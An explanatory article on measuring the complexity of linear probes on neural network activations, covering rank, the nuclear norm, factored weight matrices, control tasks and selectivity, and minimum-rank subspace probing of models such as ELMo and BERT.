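# Nuclear norm and matrix rank as measures of linear probe complexity

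## Linear probes, matrix rank and the nuclear norm

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to test whether they carry some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or a statement's truth. The network's own weights stay fixed while the probe learns. The rank and nuclear norm of the probe's weight matrix serve as measures of its complexity. Complexity matters because a sufficiently powerful probe can score well on almost anything, and its score is then no longer evidence about the network.

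*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes under that name. For a given input, a layer of the network produces a vector h, called the representation, and the number d of its coordinates is its width. The probe multiplies h by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b, which gives one score for each of K classes. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the sum of the results, so the probe's output is softmax(Wh + b). Training adjusts only W and b to make the correct labels probable. This problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

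Alain and Bengio attached such probes to successive blocks of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict each image's class. The error fell from 0.99 on the raw input to 0.31 at the last block, dropping at nearly every step. Information about the image becomes easier for a linear classifier to extract with depth, although the amount of information cannot increase, because later layers are computed from earlier ones. Probes are now also used on language models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that separates true from false statements with 94% accuracy, using preprocessed activations from the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B.

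A probe's high accuracy is hard to interpret. Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, points out that researchers have taken it as a sign of several different things, often without defining them, and that it may reveal more about the probe than about the network. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives an example. A part-of-speech probe may learn only to match the vector for "walk" with the label "verb", and do the same for every other word in the training data. Such a dictionary can score well because many words nearly always have the same tag, even if the representation only identifies the word.

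A version of the problem appears in Alain and Bengio's experiments. They probed a small handwritten-digit network before training it, and the probes' test error still fell from 8% to 2% across its randomly initialised layers. They compared probes to thermometers but warned that a probe with too many input features might fit even random labels, which would make the measurement meaningless. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) instead compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. They proposed control tasks, on which a probe can succeed only by memorising.

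One common response is to insist on linear probes because they are simple, but a linear probe can still have many parameters. A probe with 17 classes on a representation of width 768 has 13,056 weights in W, and *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that linear probes can do well on random control tasks by exploiting the many dimensions available. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) takes the opposite approach and recommends the most powerful probe one can train, on the grounds that it gives the best estimate of how much information the representation contains. But under a weak assumption, a representation of a word in context contains as much information about the linguistic task as the sentence itself, so the best attainable accuracy depends on the sentence, and we learn little about the network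 from it.

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, concluded that a probe's accuracy and complexity must be reported together. High accuracy is reason to credit the representation if the probe has little capacity, but a probe with a lot of capacity may instead have, in their phrase, "learned the task". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same point. Reporting complexity requires a measure of the probe's capacity, and the obvious starting point is its weight matrix W.

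### Singular values, rank and the nuclear norm

Suppose a probe sorts words into nouns, verbs and adjectives from a representation of only four coordinates. Then K is 3, d is 4, and W has one row per class. Let it be this matrix:

| Class | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Coordinate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Verb | −3 | −5 | 2 | 0 |
| Adjective | −2 | 2 | −4 | 0 |

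The singular value decomposition rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a unit vector in the representation space, and each u is a unit vector in the space of class scores. The v's are perpendicular to one another, as are the u's. The numbers σ are the singular values, which are never negative. Each piece acts on h by taking h's component along v, multiplying it by σ, and adding u times the result to the class scores.

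For the matrix above, v₁ points along (1, 1, 0, 0), so the first piece, with singular value 8, depends on the sum of the first two coordinates. A large sum raises the noun score and lowers the verb score by the same amount. The second piece, with singular value 6, depends on the component of the input along (1, −1, 2, 0). A large component raises both the noun and verb scores and lowers the adjective score. A 3-by-4 matrix has three singular values, and here the third is 0.

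The rank of W is its number of non-zero singular values, here 2, so the probe's prediction depends on h along only two independent directions. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, here 8 + 6 = 14. Unlike the rank, the nuclear norm weights each direction by how strongly the probe amplifies it.

Two other measures of size come up alongside these. The operator norm is the largest singular value, 8. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values: √(64 + 36) = 10. Recht, Fazel and Parrilo (2007), in *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization*, set out how they relate for a matrix of rank r:

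operator norm ≤ Frobenius norm ≤ nuclear norm ≤ √r × Frobenius norm ≤ r × operator norm

In the example this reads 8 ≤ 10 ≤ 14 ≤ 14.14 ≤ 16.

The Frobenius and nuclear norms are easy to confuse, and Pimentel and colleagues do so in one passage of *Pareto Probing*. They treat a prior distribution based on the squared nuclear norm as equivalent to a matrix normal distribution, but the exponent of a matrix normal distribution contains the squared Frobenius norm. For the matrix above, the squared nuclear norm is 196 and the squared Frobenius norm is 100. The two are equal only when W has rank 1 or is zero. This matters because ordinary weight decay penalises the Frobenius norm, and that penalty affects rank quite differently from a nuclear norm penalty, as the last part of this section describes.

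### Equivalent weight matrices and the two-class probe

Different weight matrices can give the same probe. Adding a vector c to every row of W raises every class score by c·h. This multiplies the softmax numerator and every term of the denominator by e^(c·h), which cancels, so the probabilities don't change for any input.

Adding the same vector to every row can change the matrix's rank and nuclear norm without changing the probe's predictions. In the example, adding (0, 0, 0, 1) to every row turns the last column into a column of ones. The matrix gains a third singular value, √3, which raises its rank from 2 to 3 and its nuclear norm from 14 to about 15.7. Someone who compared these values carelessly would conclude that the second probe is more complex than the first.

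Subtracting the average row from every row before measuring solves this problem. Each column then sums to zero, as in the original example, so the rows are linearly dependent and the rank is at most the smaller of K − 1 and d. This subtraction is a projection, which cannot increase any singular value, so the centred matrix has the smallest rank and nuclear norm of all the matrices that define the same probe.

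During plain gradient descent without a penalty, the changes to W always sum to zero across the classes, because the predicted probabilities and the true labels both sum to 1. The average row therefore stays at its random initial value. If the representation is wide enough, the trained probe's computed rank will usually be K, even though only K − 1 directions affect the predictions. A nuclear norm penalty removes the extra direction, because any non-zero average row adds to the norm without improving the fit.

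A two-class probe uses only one direction of the representation h, however many coordinates h has. If the rows of its weight matrix are w₁ and w₂, and w = w₁ − w₂, then the probability of the first class depends only on w·h and a bias. Every two-class probe that uses its input therefore has rank 1 after centring. This means rank cannot distinguish a simple two-class probe from a complicated one, even though a wider representation gives the probe more weights with which to fit the labels.

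The nuclear norm of a two-class probe is also the length of w, up to a constant factor. The centred rows are w/2 and −w/2, so the one non-zero singular value is the length of w divided by √2. Logistic regression software usually stores the probe as a single row w, which makes the nuclear norm equal to the length of w. Comparisons of norms between two-class probes should therefore use the same convention throughout.

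The length of w controls how confident the probe is. If w·h plus the bias equals 1 for some input, the probability of the first class is about 0.73. Doubling w and the bias raises this probability to about 0.88. The probe's norm has doubled, but it still picks the same class for every input, so its accuracy does not change.

### Why the nuclear norm stands in for rank

Rank measures more directly than the nuclear norm how much of the representation a probe uses, but it is hard to optimise. For example, the 2-by-2 matrix with 1 and ε on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has rank 2 for every nonzero ε, however small, and rank 1 when ε is zero. The gradient of the rank is zero at every nonzero ε, so gradient descent on the rank cannot move ε towards zero.

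Rank is also not convex. A function is convex if its value at the average of two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points. The diagonal matrices with diagonals (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have rank 1, but their average has rank 2. Recht and colleagues note that finding the lowest-rank matrix that satisfies a set of linear equations is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method for all cases is known.

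The nuclear norm is convex and continuous. For the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and ε, where ε is positive, it equals 1 + ε, so reducing ε always lowers the norm. The norm has a kink, where it is not differentiable, wherever a singular value reaches zero. Because of this kink, a nuclear norm penalty can push a weak singular value all the way to zero and keep it there, which lowers the rank.

*Reduced rank regression via adaptive nuclear norm penalization* (Chen, Dong and Chan, 2012) places the rank and nuclear norm penalties in a wider family of penalties on singular values. A rank penalty counts the non-zero singular values, a nuclear norm penalty adds them up, and a ridge penalty (the ordinary squared penalty on weights) adds up their squares. According to the paper, when the task is to approximate a given matrix under squared error, the rank penalty removes every singular value below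 a threshold and leaves the others unchanged, while the nuclear norm penalty subtracts the same amount from every singular value and sets any that would become negative to zero.

In the example with singular values 8 and 6, a threshold of 7 gives 8 and 0 under the rank penalty, and 1 and 0 under the nuclear norm penalty. Both results have rank 1, but the nuclear norm penalty shrinks the remaining singular value to an eighth of its original size. With a threshold of 2, the rank penalty changes nothing, while the nuclear norm penalty gives 6 and 4, so the rank is still 2. A lower nuclear norm can therefore mean fewer directions or only weaker ones. Softmax training does not follow these formulas exactly, but the same ambiguity remains.

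The formal case for substituting the nuclear norm for rank comes from control engineering. In *A Rank Minimization Heuristic with Application to Minimum Order System Approximation*, Fazel, Hindi and Boyd (2001) wanted to approximate a complicated linear system with a simpler one, which amounts to making certain matrices low in rank. They minimised the nuclear norm instead of the rank and, in one numerical example, got a sixth-order approximation of an eighth-order system. They also proved that, on the set of matrices whose largest singular value is at most 1, the nuclear norm is the convex envelope of rank, meaning the largest convex function that never exceeds it.

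If no singular value exceeds 1, the nuclear norm is a lower bound on the rank, because each non-zero singular value adds 1 to the rank and at most 1 to the nuclear norm. Fazel and colleagues use conjugate functions to prove that it is the tightest convex lower bound, but a shorter argument uses weighted averages. A matrix with singular values 0.8 and 0.3 is a weighted average of three matrices with the same singular vectors: one with singular values 1 and 1 (weight 0.3), one with 1 and 0 (weight 0.5), and the zero matrix (weight 0.2). Their ranks are 2, 1 and 0, which have a weighted average of 1.1. A convex function that never exceeds the rank can therefore be at most 1.1 at the original matrix, which is its nuclear norm. The same argument works for any singular values between 0 and 1.

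The nuclear norm is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on rank when a matrix has a singular value greater than 1. The 3-by-4 example, for instance, has rank 2 and nuclear norm 14. The table compares this matrix with rescaled copies of itself and with two other matrices. Both rank and nuclear norm depend only on the singular values.

| Matrix | Non-zero singular values | Rank | Nuclear norm | Nuclear norm ÷ largest singular value |
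|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example, W | 8, 6 | 2 | 14 | 1.75 |
| W doubled | 16, 12 | 2 | 28 | 1.75 |
| W divided by 8 | 1, 0.75 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| One strong direction | 20 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Ten weak directions | 0.5, ten times | 10 | 5 | 10 |

Doubling W doubles its nuclear norm but doesn't change its rank. The two measures can also give opposite orderings of complexity. In the last two rows, the rank-10 matrix has a quarter of the nuclear norm of the rank-1 matrix.

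Pimentel and colleagues, citing Recht and colleagues, call the nuclear norm the tightest convex relaxation of the rank, but they omit the condition that no singular value exceeds 1. Ordinary probe training does not enforce this condition. If all the singular values are known to stay below some bound M, the tightest convex lower bound on the rank is the nuclear norm divided by M, as both Fazel and colleagues and Recht and colleagues state. This makes the comparison valid within a single problem where M is fixed in advance, but it gives no common scale for two probes whose weights have grown to different sizes. The weights also depend on the units of the input, since activations ten times smaller need weights ten times larger to produce the same predictions.

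The last column of the table gives the ratio of the nuclear norm to the largest singular value, which does not depend on the matrix's overall scale. For any non-zero matrix, this ratio is at most the rank r, because the nuclear norm is at most r times the largest singular value. It equals the rank when all the non-zero singular values are the same, and falls towards 1 when one direction dominates. For example, singular values of 8 and 0.01 give a rank of 2 and a ratio of about 1.001, which is arguably the better description of such a probe. But the ratio is not convex, as the diagonal matrices (1, 0) and (0, 1) again show, since each has a ratio of 1 and their average has a ratio of 2. It is therefore easier to use for describing a finished probe than for training one. For two classes, the ratio is always 1 after centring, so it is no more informative than rank.

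### Limiting the rank with two factors

Writing W as a product ABᵀ, where A is K × r and B is d × r, strictly limits its rank without requiring the rank to be computed. The rank of W cannot exceed r, whatever values A and B take in training. The probe first reduces h to the r numbers in Bᵀh, then computes all its class scores from them. Pimentel and colleagues describe this construction for probes.

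Factoring the weight matrix also reduces the number of weights. The probe with 17 classes and width 768 has 13,056 weights as a single matrix, but only 2 × (17 + 768) = 1,570 as two factors with r = 2. However, the training problem is no longer convex in the entries of the factors, so it can have local minima that are not global, unlike the unfactored problem.

Factoring changes the effect of weight decay, the common practice of penalising the sum of the squared weights. In the simplest case, a single weight w = 6 is written as a product of two numbers a and b, with a penalty of half of a² + b². The penalty is 18.5 for 1 × 6 and 6.5 for 2 × 3. It is smallest for √6 × √6, where it equals 6, the size of w itself. The squared penalty on the factors therefore acts as an unsquared penalty on their product.

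The same thing happens with matrices. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, start from the known fact that half the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of A and B is never less than the nuclear norm of W = ABᵀ. The two are equal when AᵀA = BᵀB, in which case the nonzero singular values of each factor are the square roots of those of W. For the 3-by-4 example, the smallest value of this half-sum over all pairs of factors is exactly 14.

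They then prove that, for any differentiable loss with weight decay of strength λ > 0 on both factors, every local minimum has this balance. At each one, the product ABᵀ is also a local minimum, among matrices of the permitted rank, of the loss with weight decay replaced by a penalty of λ times the nuclear norm of the product. The correspondence also holds in the other direction. In an idealised gradient descent with very small steps, the gap between the two penalised losses shrinks exponentially as long as the factors stay bounded, so the pressure towards low rank begins well before training ends.

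Weight decay on W as a single matrix has no such effect. Kobayashi and colleagues work out both cases for a linear model with squared error and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. Suppose the best unpenalised solution has singular values 8 and 6, and λ = 7. With two factors and enough columns in each, weight decay subtracts λ from each singular value, stopping at zero, as Chen and colleagues describe. This gives 1 and 0. With a single matrix, weight decay divides each singular value by 1 + λ, which gives 1 and 0.75, so the matrix is much smaller but still has rank 2. Two probes trained with the same nominal weight decay can therefore differ in rank just because one of them stores W as a product.

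## Rank-limited probes tested on random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang trained rank-limited probes on real part-of-speech tags and then on random labels, to see how far the limit kept them from memorising. They used ELMo, a 2018 language model that is now obsolete, so the accuracies are only of historical interest, but the comparison is still a direct test of how a low rank restricts a probe.

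ELMo processes each sentence with two stacked layers of a recurrent network, and each layer represents every word as a vector of 1,024 numbers. Hewitt and Liang ran most of their experiments on the first layer, ELMo1. They used the Penn Treebank, a corpus in which annotators gave every word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun, plural noun or past-tense verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) repeated the part-of-speech experiment and reports 39,832 training sentences containing 950,028 words.

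### How the control task works

A word type is a distinct word, such as "dog", and its tokens are its occurrences in the text. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew one of the 45 tags at random for each type and gave it to every token of that type. "Dog" might be labeled a preposition and "cat" a past-tense verb. They drew the tags in proportion to their frequencies in the real task, so that each would be about as common in the control task.

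Nothing that ELMo learned about grammar helps with these labels, because Hewitt and Liang invented them after its training and drew each one independently. The probe has to identify the word from h and produce the label it has stored for that word. Hewitt and Liang scored the probes on sentences outside the training set, so the probe must also recognise the word in a new context. For words that never occur in the training sentences it can only guess, which puts a ceiling on its accuracy. (Later work shuffles labels token by token instead, so that nothing carries over from one occurrence of a word to the next.)

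Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97 on tags and 95 on the control task's random labels has a selectivity of 2, and could have reached most of its tag accuracy by memorising one tag per word. However, the control task only measures how much a probe can memorise, and the probe may memorise less when it learns the real tags.

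### Results at full rank and at rank 10

Hewitt and Liang limited the rank to at most r by factoring the weight matrix, with r set to 2, 4, 10 or 45. Their default r of 1,000 does not restrict a linear probe with 45 classes. They also trained probes with a hidden layer, which apply a nonlinear function between two weight matrices. They limited these probes by reducing the hidden layer from its default of 1,000 units. The table gives percentages on ELMo1.

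| Probe | Real tags | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, ten units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Cutting the linear probe's rank to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on the real tags and 7.2 points on the random labels. Ten directions of ELMo1 are therefore enough to tag parts of speech almost as accurately as before, but they also let a probe give the correct random label to 64% of the words.

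Dropout, which randomly zeroes part of the input during training, lowered the linear probe's control accuracy by 3.9 points without limiting its rank, more than half the reduction from the rank limit. Dropout did not help the hidden-layer probe, whose default version beat the default linear probe by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 on random labels. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for part-of-speech tagging, which suggests that a probe needs fewer examples to learn real tags than random ones.

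Limiting rank was not always the most effective way to reduce memorisation. In a second task, the probe predicted which other word in the sentence each word depends on. The control version randomly assigned each word type one of three answers: the word itself, the first word or the last word. A probe that scored pairs of words through a single matrix reached 89.0 on the real task and 82.4 on the control. Adding dropout, again with no limit on rank, changed these scores to 90.4 and 73.7, so the probe became better at the real task and much worse at memorising.

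The paper is inconsistent about the last row of the table above. The caption of its results table gives a rank or hidden size of 10 for all the tagging probes that Hewitt and Liang selected, while the running text gives 10 for the linear probe and 45 for the hidden-layer probes. The introduction and Hewitt's 2019 blog post about the work, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, both recommend ten hidden units, so the caption is more likely to be right. For one of the dependency probes, the caption gives a rank limit of 50 where the text gives weight decay. Both give rank 10 for the linear tagging probe, so the inconsistency does not affect its figure of 64.0.

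### Why rank 10 restrains memorisation so little

Hewitt and Liang do not count the free parameters of their probes, but the count is easy to work out. Two factors with r columns each hold r(K + d) numbers. Some of these are redundant, because multiplying one factor by an invertible r × r matrix and the other by the matching inverse leaves the product unchanged. An r × r matrix has r² entries, so the number of free parameters in a K × d matrix of rank r is

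r(K + d − r)

With K = 45 and d = 1,024, this gives 46,080 free parameters at rank 45 and 10,590 at rank 10. Centring the rows, as softmax allows, lowers these counts only slightly, to 45,056 and 10,580. The rank limit removes 77% of the free parameters but lowers control accuracy by only a tenth.

Most of the remaining freedom is in the choice of directions. The rank-10 probe's factors use 10,240 numbers to specify ten directions in the representation, and only 450 to convert the ten resulting values into class scores. Rank is the number of directions, so it doesn't measure the freedom to choose each one, which grows with the width of the representation.

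A low rank also doesn't prevent the probe from telling many labels apart. In principle, two directions are enough for all 45 labels. If the rows of W point in evenly spaced directions around a circle, each label has the highest score in its own wedge of the plane. The hard part is finding directions that place words with the same random label in the same region. With 1,024 coordinates to combine, training can evidently do this for many words.

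It is less clear how many word types the rank-10 probe has memorised. The hundred or so most common words make up around half of ordinary English text, so a probe could label 64% of the tokens correctly while missing most of the vocabulary. The rank-10 probe has memorised much of the random table when words are weighted by frequency, but possibly only a small share of its entries.

The hidden-layer probe gives another reason not to infer memorisation from the number of parameters. With ten hidden units it has 10,690 weights, the same number as the two factors of the rank-10 linear probe, and both probes reduce the representation to ten numbers before they score the classes. Apart from a few biases, they differ only in the nonlinear function between the two matrices, yet the hidden-layer probe scores 80.6 on random labels and the linear probe 64.0. If the hidden-layer probe in fact had 45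 hidden units, it had 48,105 weights and should be compared with the full-rank linear probe, which has 46,080. It still scores 9.4 points higher.

### The same probe on different layers

Control accuracy can also change while the probe stays the same. Hewitt and Liang trained their default linear probe on ELMo's second layer (ELMo2) and on a baseline called Proj0, which passes ELMo's context-free word vectors through a recurrent network with untrained weights. The accuracy on random labels is the tag accuracy minus the selectivity they report.

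| Representation | Real tags | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proj0 | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes learn random labels 6.0 points more accurately from ELMo1 than from ELMo2. The higher tagging accuracy that several earlier studies found with ELMo1 therefore does not by itself show that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Moving up one layer lowers control accuracy almost as much as cutting the rank from 45 to 10 does. The probes on the two layers have the same rank and the same number of parameters, so no measure computed from the permitted size of W could reflect this difference.

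Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from ELMo1 because that layer is closer to the input, and that the probe uses this when it learns the real tags. In the blog post, Hewitt adds that the result is consistent with this explanation but does not confirm it.

Hewitt and Liang draw a firmer conclusion from the comparison with Proj0. A hidden-layer probe scores 97.1 on Proj0 and 97.0 on ELMo2, so accuracy alone gives no sign that ELMo's training helps with tagging. But the probe's selectivity is 1.6 on Proj0 and 8.8 on ELMo2. They infer that the probe on ELMo2 cannot rely on word identity as much, and must use something that ELMo learned about parts of speech. The argument is partly convincing, but the same figures imply that this probe gets 88.2% of the random labels right, so word identity remains largely available in ELMo2 too.

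Voita and Titov found the same ordering with a probe that has two hidden layers. Its accuracy on random labels was 96.3% from ELMo's context-free word vectors, 91.9% from ELMo1 and 89.4% from ELMo2. They also measured description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations, including the bits that describe the probe. On ELMo1, the real tags took 85 kilobits and the random labels 470, although the accuracies were only 5.6 points apart. On ELMo2, the figures were 103 and 612. A rank limit caps the capacity a probe may use, whereas description length estimates how much the task required, and by that estimate the random labels required more than five times as much as the real tags.

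### Whether memorisation should count against a probe

Selectivity penalises memorisation. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, first author Tiago Pimentel, who also led *Pareto Probing*, and his colleagues question why it should. Knowing a language involves a lot of memory. People learn words one at a time, and an English speaker has to memorise that "dog" is a noun. A criterion that favours probes that memorise poorly therefore seems to exclude part of what it is meant to find.

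The paper's experiments strengthen this concern. In eleven languages, Pimentel and his co-authors estimated how much information about parts of speech they could extract from multilingual BERT, a transformer language model, and from fastText, which assigns each word type a single vector regardless of context. BERT yielded more information in only five of the languages. If a word's identity largely determines its part-of-speech tag, a good tagger will depend heavily on that identity.

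They also criticise the design of the control task. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging depend on context. The ideal solution is then a lookup with no learned parameters that returns the label the word had in the training data, or the most frequent label if the word is new.

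Hewitt and Liang had given one example of how a less selective probe can do harm. Their hidden-layer probe often tagged singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural, and the linear probe made this mistake much less often. They guessed, but did not test, that the more flexible probe was combining separate signs that a word is plural and that it is a name. The critics answer that the hidden-layer probe is more accurate overall, so the linear probe must misread the representation more often in other places, but they did not test their explanation either.

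The best reply to the general objection is that selectivity concerns the probe's memorization, regardless of the role memory plays in language. A probe that looks up each word's tag learned those tags from the annotators' labels, and it could do the same on a network that has learned no grammar. The lookup with no parameters illustrates the problem because its whole table is in the training data, which a parameter count doesn't include.

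Pimentel accepted part of this view within the year. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues stopped choosing probes for accuracy alone, although they did not adopt selectivity.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to settle the matter formally. They write the probe's expected loss as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag, I(T; R) is the information the representation carries about the tag, and KL(p ‖ q) measures how far the probe's probabilities q are from the true probabilities p. They argue that a low loss can come from an informative representation or from a probe that has learned the task, as Hewitt and Liang claimed.

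The equation supports a weaker claim, that two probes on the same representation can differ in loss only because of the probes. KL(p ‖ q) is never negative, so even a perfect probe cannot push the loss below H(T) − I(T; R), and a low loss always requires an informative representation. The equation also doesn't distinguish a representation that encodes the part of speech from one that merely identifies the word, which is the distinction Hewitt and Liang wanted to draw.

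Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that selectivity is nearly equivalent to the criterion Pimentel and his co-authors proposed to replace it, which keeps the real labels and degrades the representation. But across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion correlate no better, but correlations this low are weak evidence that the two criteria can replace each other.

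Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) avoid the dispute in *Conditional probing* by giving the probe the word's identity as an input. They measure only what a representation adds to a context-free word vector, so memorising words does not improve the probe's score. They found part-of-speech information accessible at deeper layers than earlier work had suggested, which is consistent with the higher selectivity of ELMo2.

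### Control accuracy on an untrained network

A second objection concerns what control accuracy measures. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) compared three ways of extracting parts of speech from GPT-2, an early transformer language model: a linear probe, a probe with hidden layers, and a prompting method. The prompting method trains a sequence of vectors to place before the input and takes the label from GPT-2's own next-token prediction, so it has no separate classifier. Li and colleagues then reset GPT-2's weights to random values and repeated the experiment.

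| Method | Real tags, trained | Random labels, trained | Real tags, reset | Random labels, reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Hidden-layer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

Prompting has the worst selectivity of the three methods on the trained network, at 19.80 compared with 40.81 for the linear probe. Yet it also appears to learn the least by itself, because on the reset network it barely beats always guessing the most common tag, which scores 12.58. Li and colleagues attribute this contradiction to the assumption that control tasks, which use random labels, test only the probe. If that were true, resetting the network would not change control accuracy, but it lowered the control accuracy of all three methods.

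They are right about the assumption, and Hewitt and Liang encouraged it by writing that only the probe itself can learn a control task. Only the probe can learn which label goes with which word, but it must first identify the word, and how easily it can do that depends on the representation. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers already relied on this, and the blog post defines selectivity for a family of probes on a given representation. Control accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a probe's capacity across different models. It remains usable for comparing ranks on one fixed representation, as in the drop from 71.2 to 64.0.

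Random weights do not always make memorisation harder. Hewitt and Liang's probe scored higher on random labels with the untrained Proj0 than with ELMo1, whereas resetting GPT-2 lowered scores on random labels. One likely reason is that Proj0 keeps ELMo's trained word vectors and randomises only the layers above them, while Li and colleagues reset the whole network. Training time may also matter, since Li and colleagues trained each method for a single pass through the data and Hewitt and Liang allowed about forty. Memorising a separate label for every word probably takes many passes, so some of the drop on the reset GPT-2 may reflect slower learning rather than a lower limit on what the probes could memorise.

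## Finding the smallest subspace that carries a feature

Besides limiting a probe's complexity, rank can measure how many directions a network uses to store a feature. A researcher lowers the probe's rank until accuracy drops, and takes the lowest rank before the drop as the number of directions. These directions span a subspace, which consists of all the vectors formed by adding multiples of them.

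### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning applied this idea to syntax in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019). A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, and the tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", an example from the accompanying blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, "was" is one link from "chef" but four from "store", even though "store" comes right before it.

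The structural probe is not a classifier. It multiplies representations by a k × d matrix B and predicts the tree distance between words i and j as a squared length:

predicted distance = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training adjusts B to bring these predictions close to the true distances. To score the probe, Hewitt and Manning joined each sentence's words into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance and measured the share of links that were correct. With a square B, which does not limit the rank, the probe placed 77.0% of links correctly on ELMo1, 79.8% on layer 7 of BERT-base and 82.5% on layer 15 of BERT-large. It placed 59.8% correctly on the untrained Proj0 baseline. Linking each word to the next, without a probe, scored 48.9%.

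Hewitt and Manning then varied k, the maximum rank of B. Accuracy stopped improving once k reached 64 or 128, although the representations have 768 coordinates in BERT-base and 1,024 in the other two models. All three models needed about the same rank, which Hewitt and Manning found curious but did not explain.

Part of the explanation may lie in the trees rather than the networks. Suppose three words form a chain, so that their tree distances are 1, 1 and 2. By Pythagoras' theorem, squared lengths can match these distances exactly only if the two links are perpendicular. The same reasoning applies to longer paths, so every link in a tree must be perpendicular to every other, and an exact match for a sentence of n words takes n − 1 directions. The Penn Treebank's training sentences average about 24 words, so a typical sentence needs about 23 directions and a long one needs more. Approximate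 distances need fewer, so this argument does not predict a rank of 64, but any network that stored trees accurately in this form would need a rank in the tens.

The rank also doesn't show what information the directions carry. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and BERT-large, and found that the probes tend to link words that are close together. When adverbs separated a subject from its verb by three words, accuracy on that link fell by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For words ten levels deep in the syntax tree, the probes did about as well as the raw activations with no trained matrix. Most links in the training data join neighbouring words, so some of what looks like a syntax subspace may record word order.

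### The lowest rank within 0.05 of the best accuracy

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, give a general procedure for finding the minimum rank. For each rank r, they train a matrix that reduces the representation to r numbers, together with a small nonlinear classifier that predicts the label from those numbers. Gradient descent cannot minimise rank directly (the usual workaround is a nuclear norm penalty), so they try every rank from 1 to 32, then 64, 128 and so on up to the full width. They then choose the lowest rank whose held-out accuracy is within 0.05 of the best.

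They ran this on ELMo and BERT-base with three tasks from the Penn Treebank, each with a random-label control. Two tasks, tagging a word's part of speech and naming the grammatical relation between two linked words, have 45 labels. The third is finding the word that a given word depends on. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Representation | Real accuracy | Real rank | Control accuracy | Control rank |
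|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | ELMo1 | 0.93 | 5 | 0.88 | 256 |
| Part of speech | BERT layer 8 | 0.88 | 7 | 0.75 | 256 |
| Type of relation | ELMo1 | 0.93 | 3 | 0.40 | 512 |
| Type of relation | BERT layer 12 | 0.88 | 6 | 0.20 | 24 |
| Dependency edge | ELMo1 | 0.84 | 13 | 0.82 | 17 |
| Dependency edge | BERT layer 8 | 0.81 | 13 | 0.71 | 12 |
| Dependency edge | BERT layer 1 | 0.71 | 17 | 0.80 | 9 |

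On the first two tasks, probes need ten directions or fewer to predict the real labels in every layer, and nearly always need far more to predict the random labels. One would expect this if the networks already group words by grammatical category, since random labels cut across those groups. Word representations tend to concentrate in a few dominant directions, but this alone can't explain the low counts for the real labels, because it would make the counts for the random labels low too.

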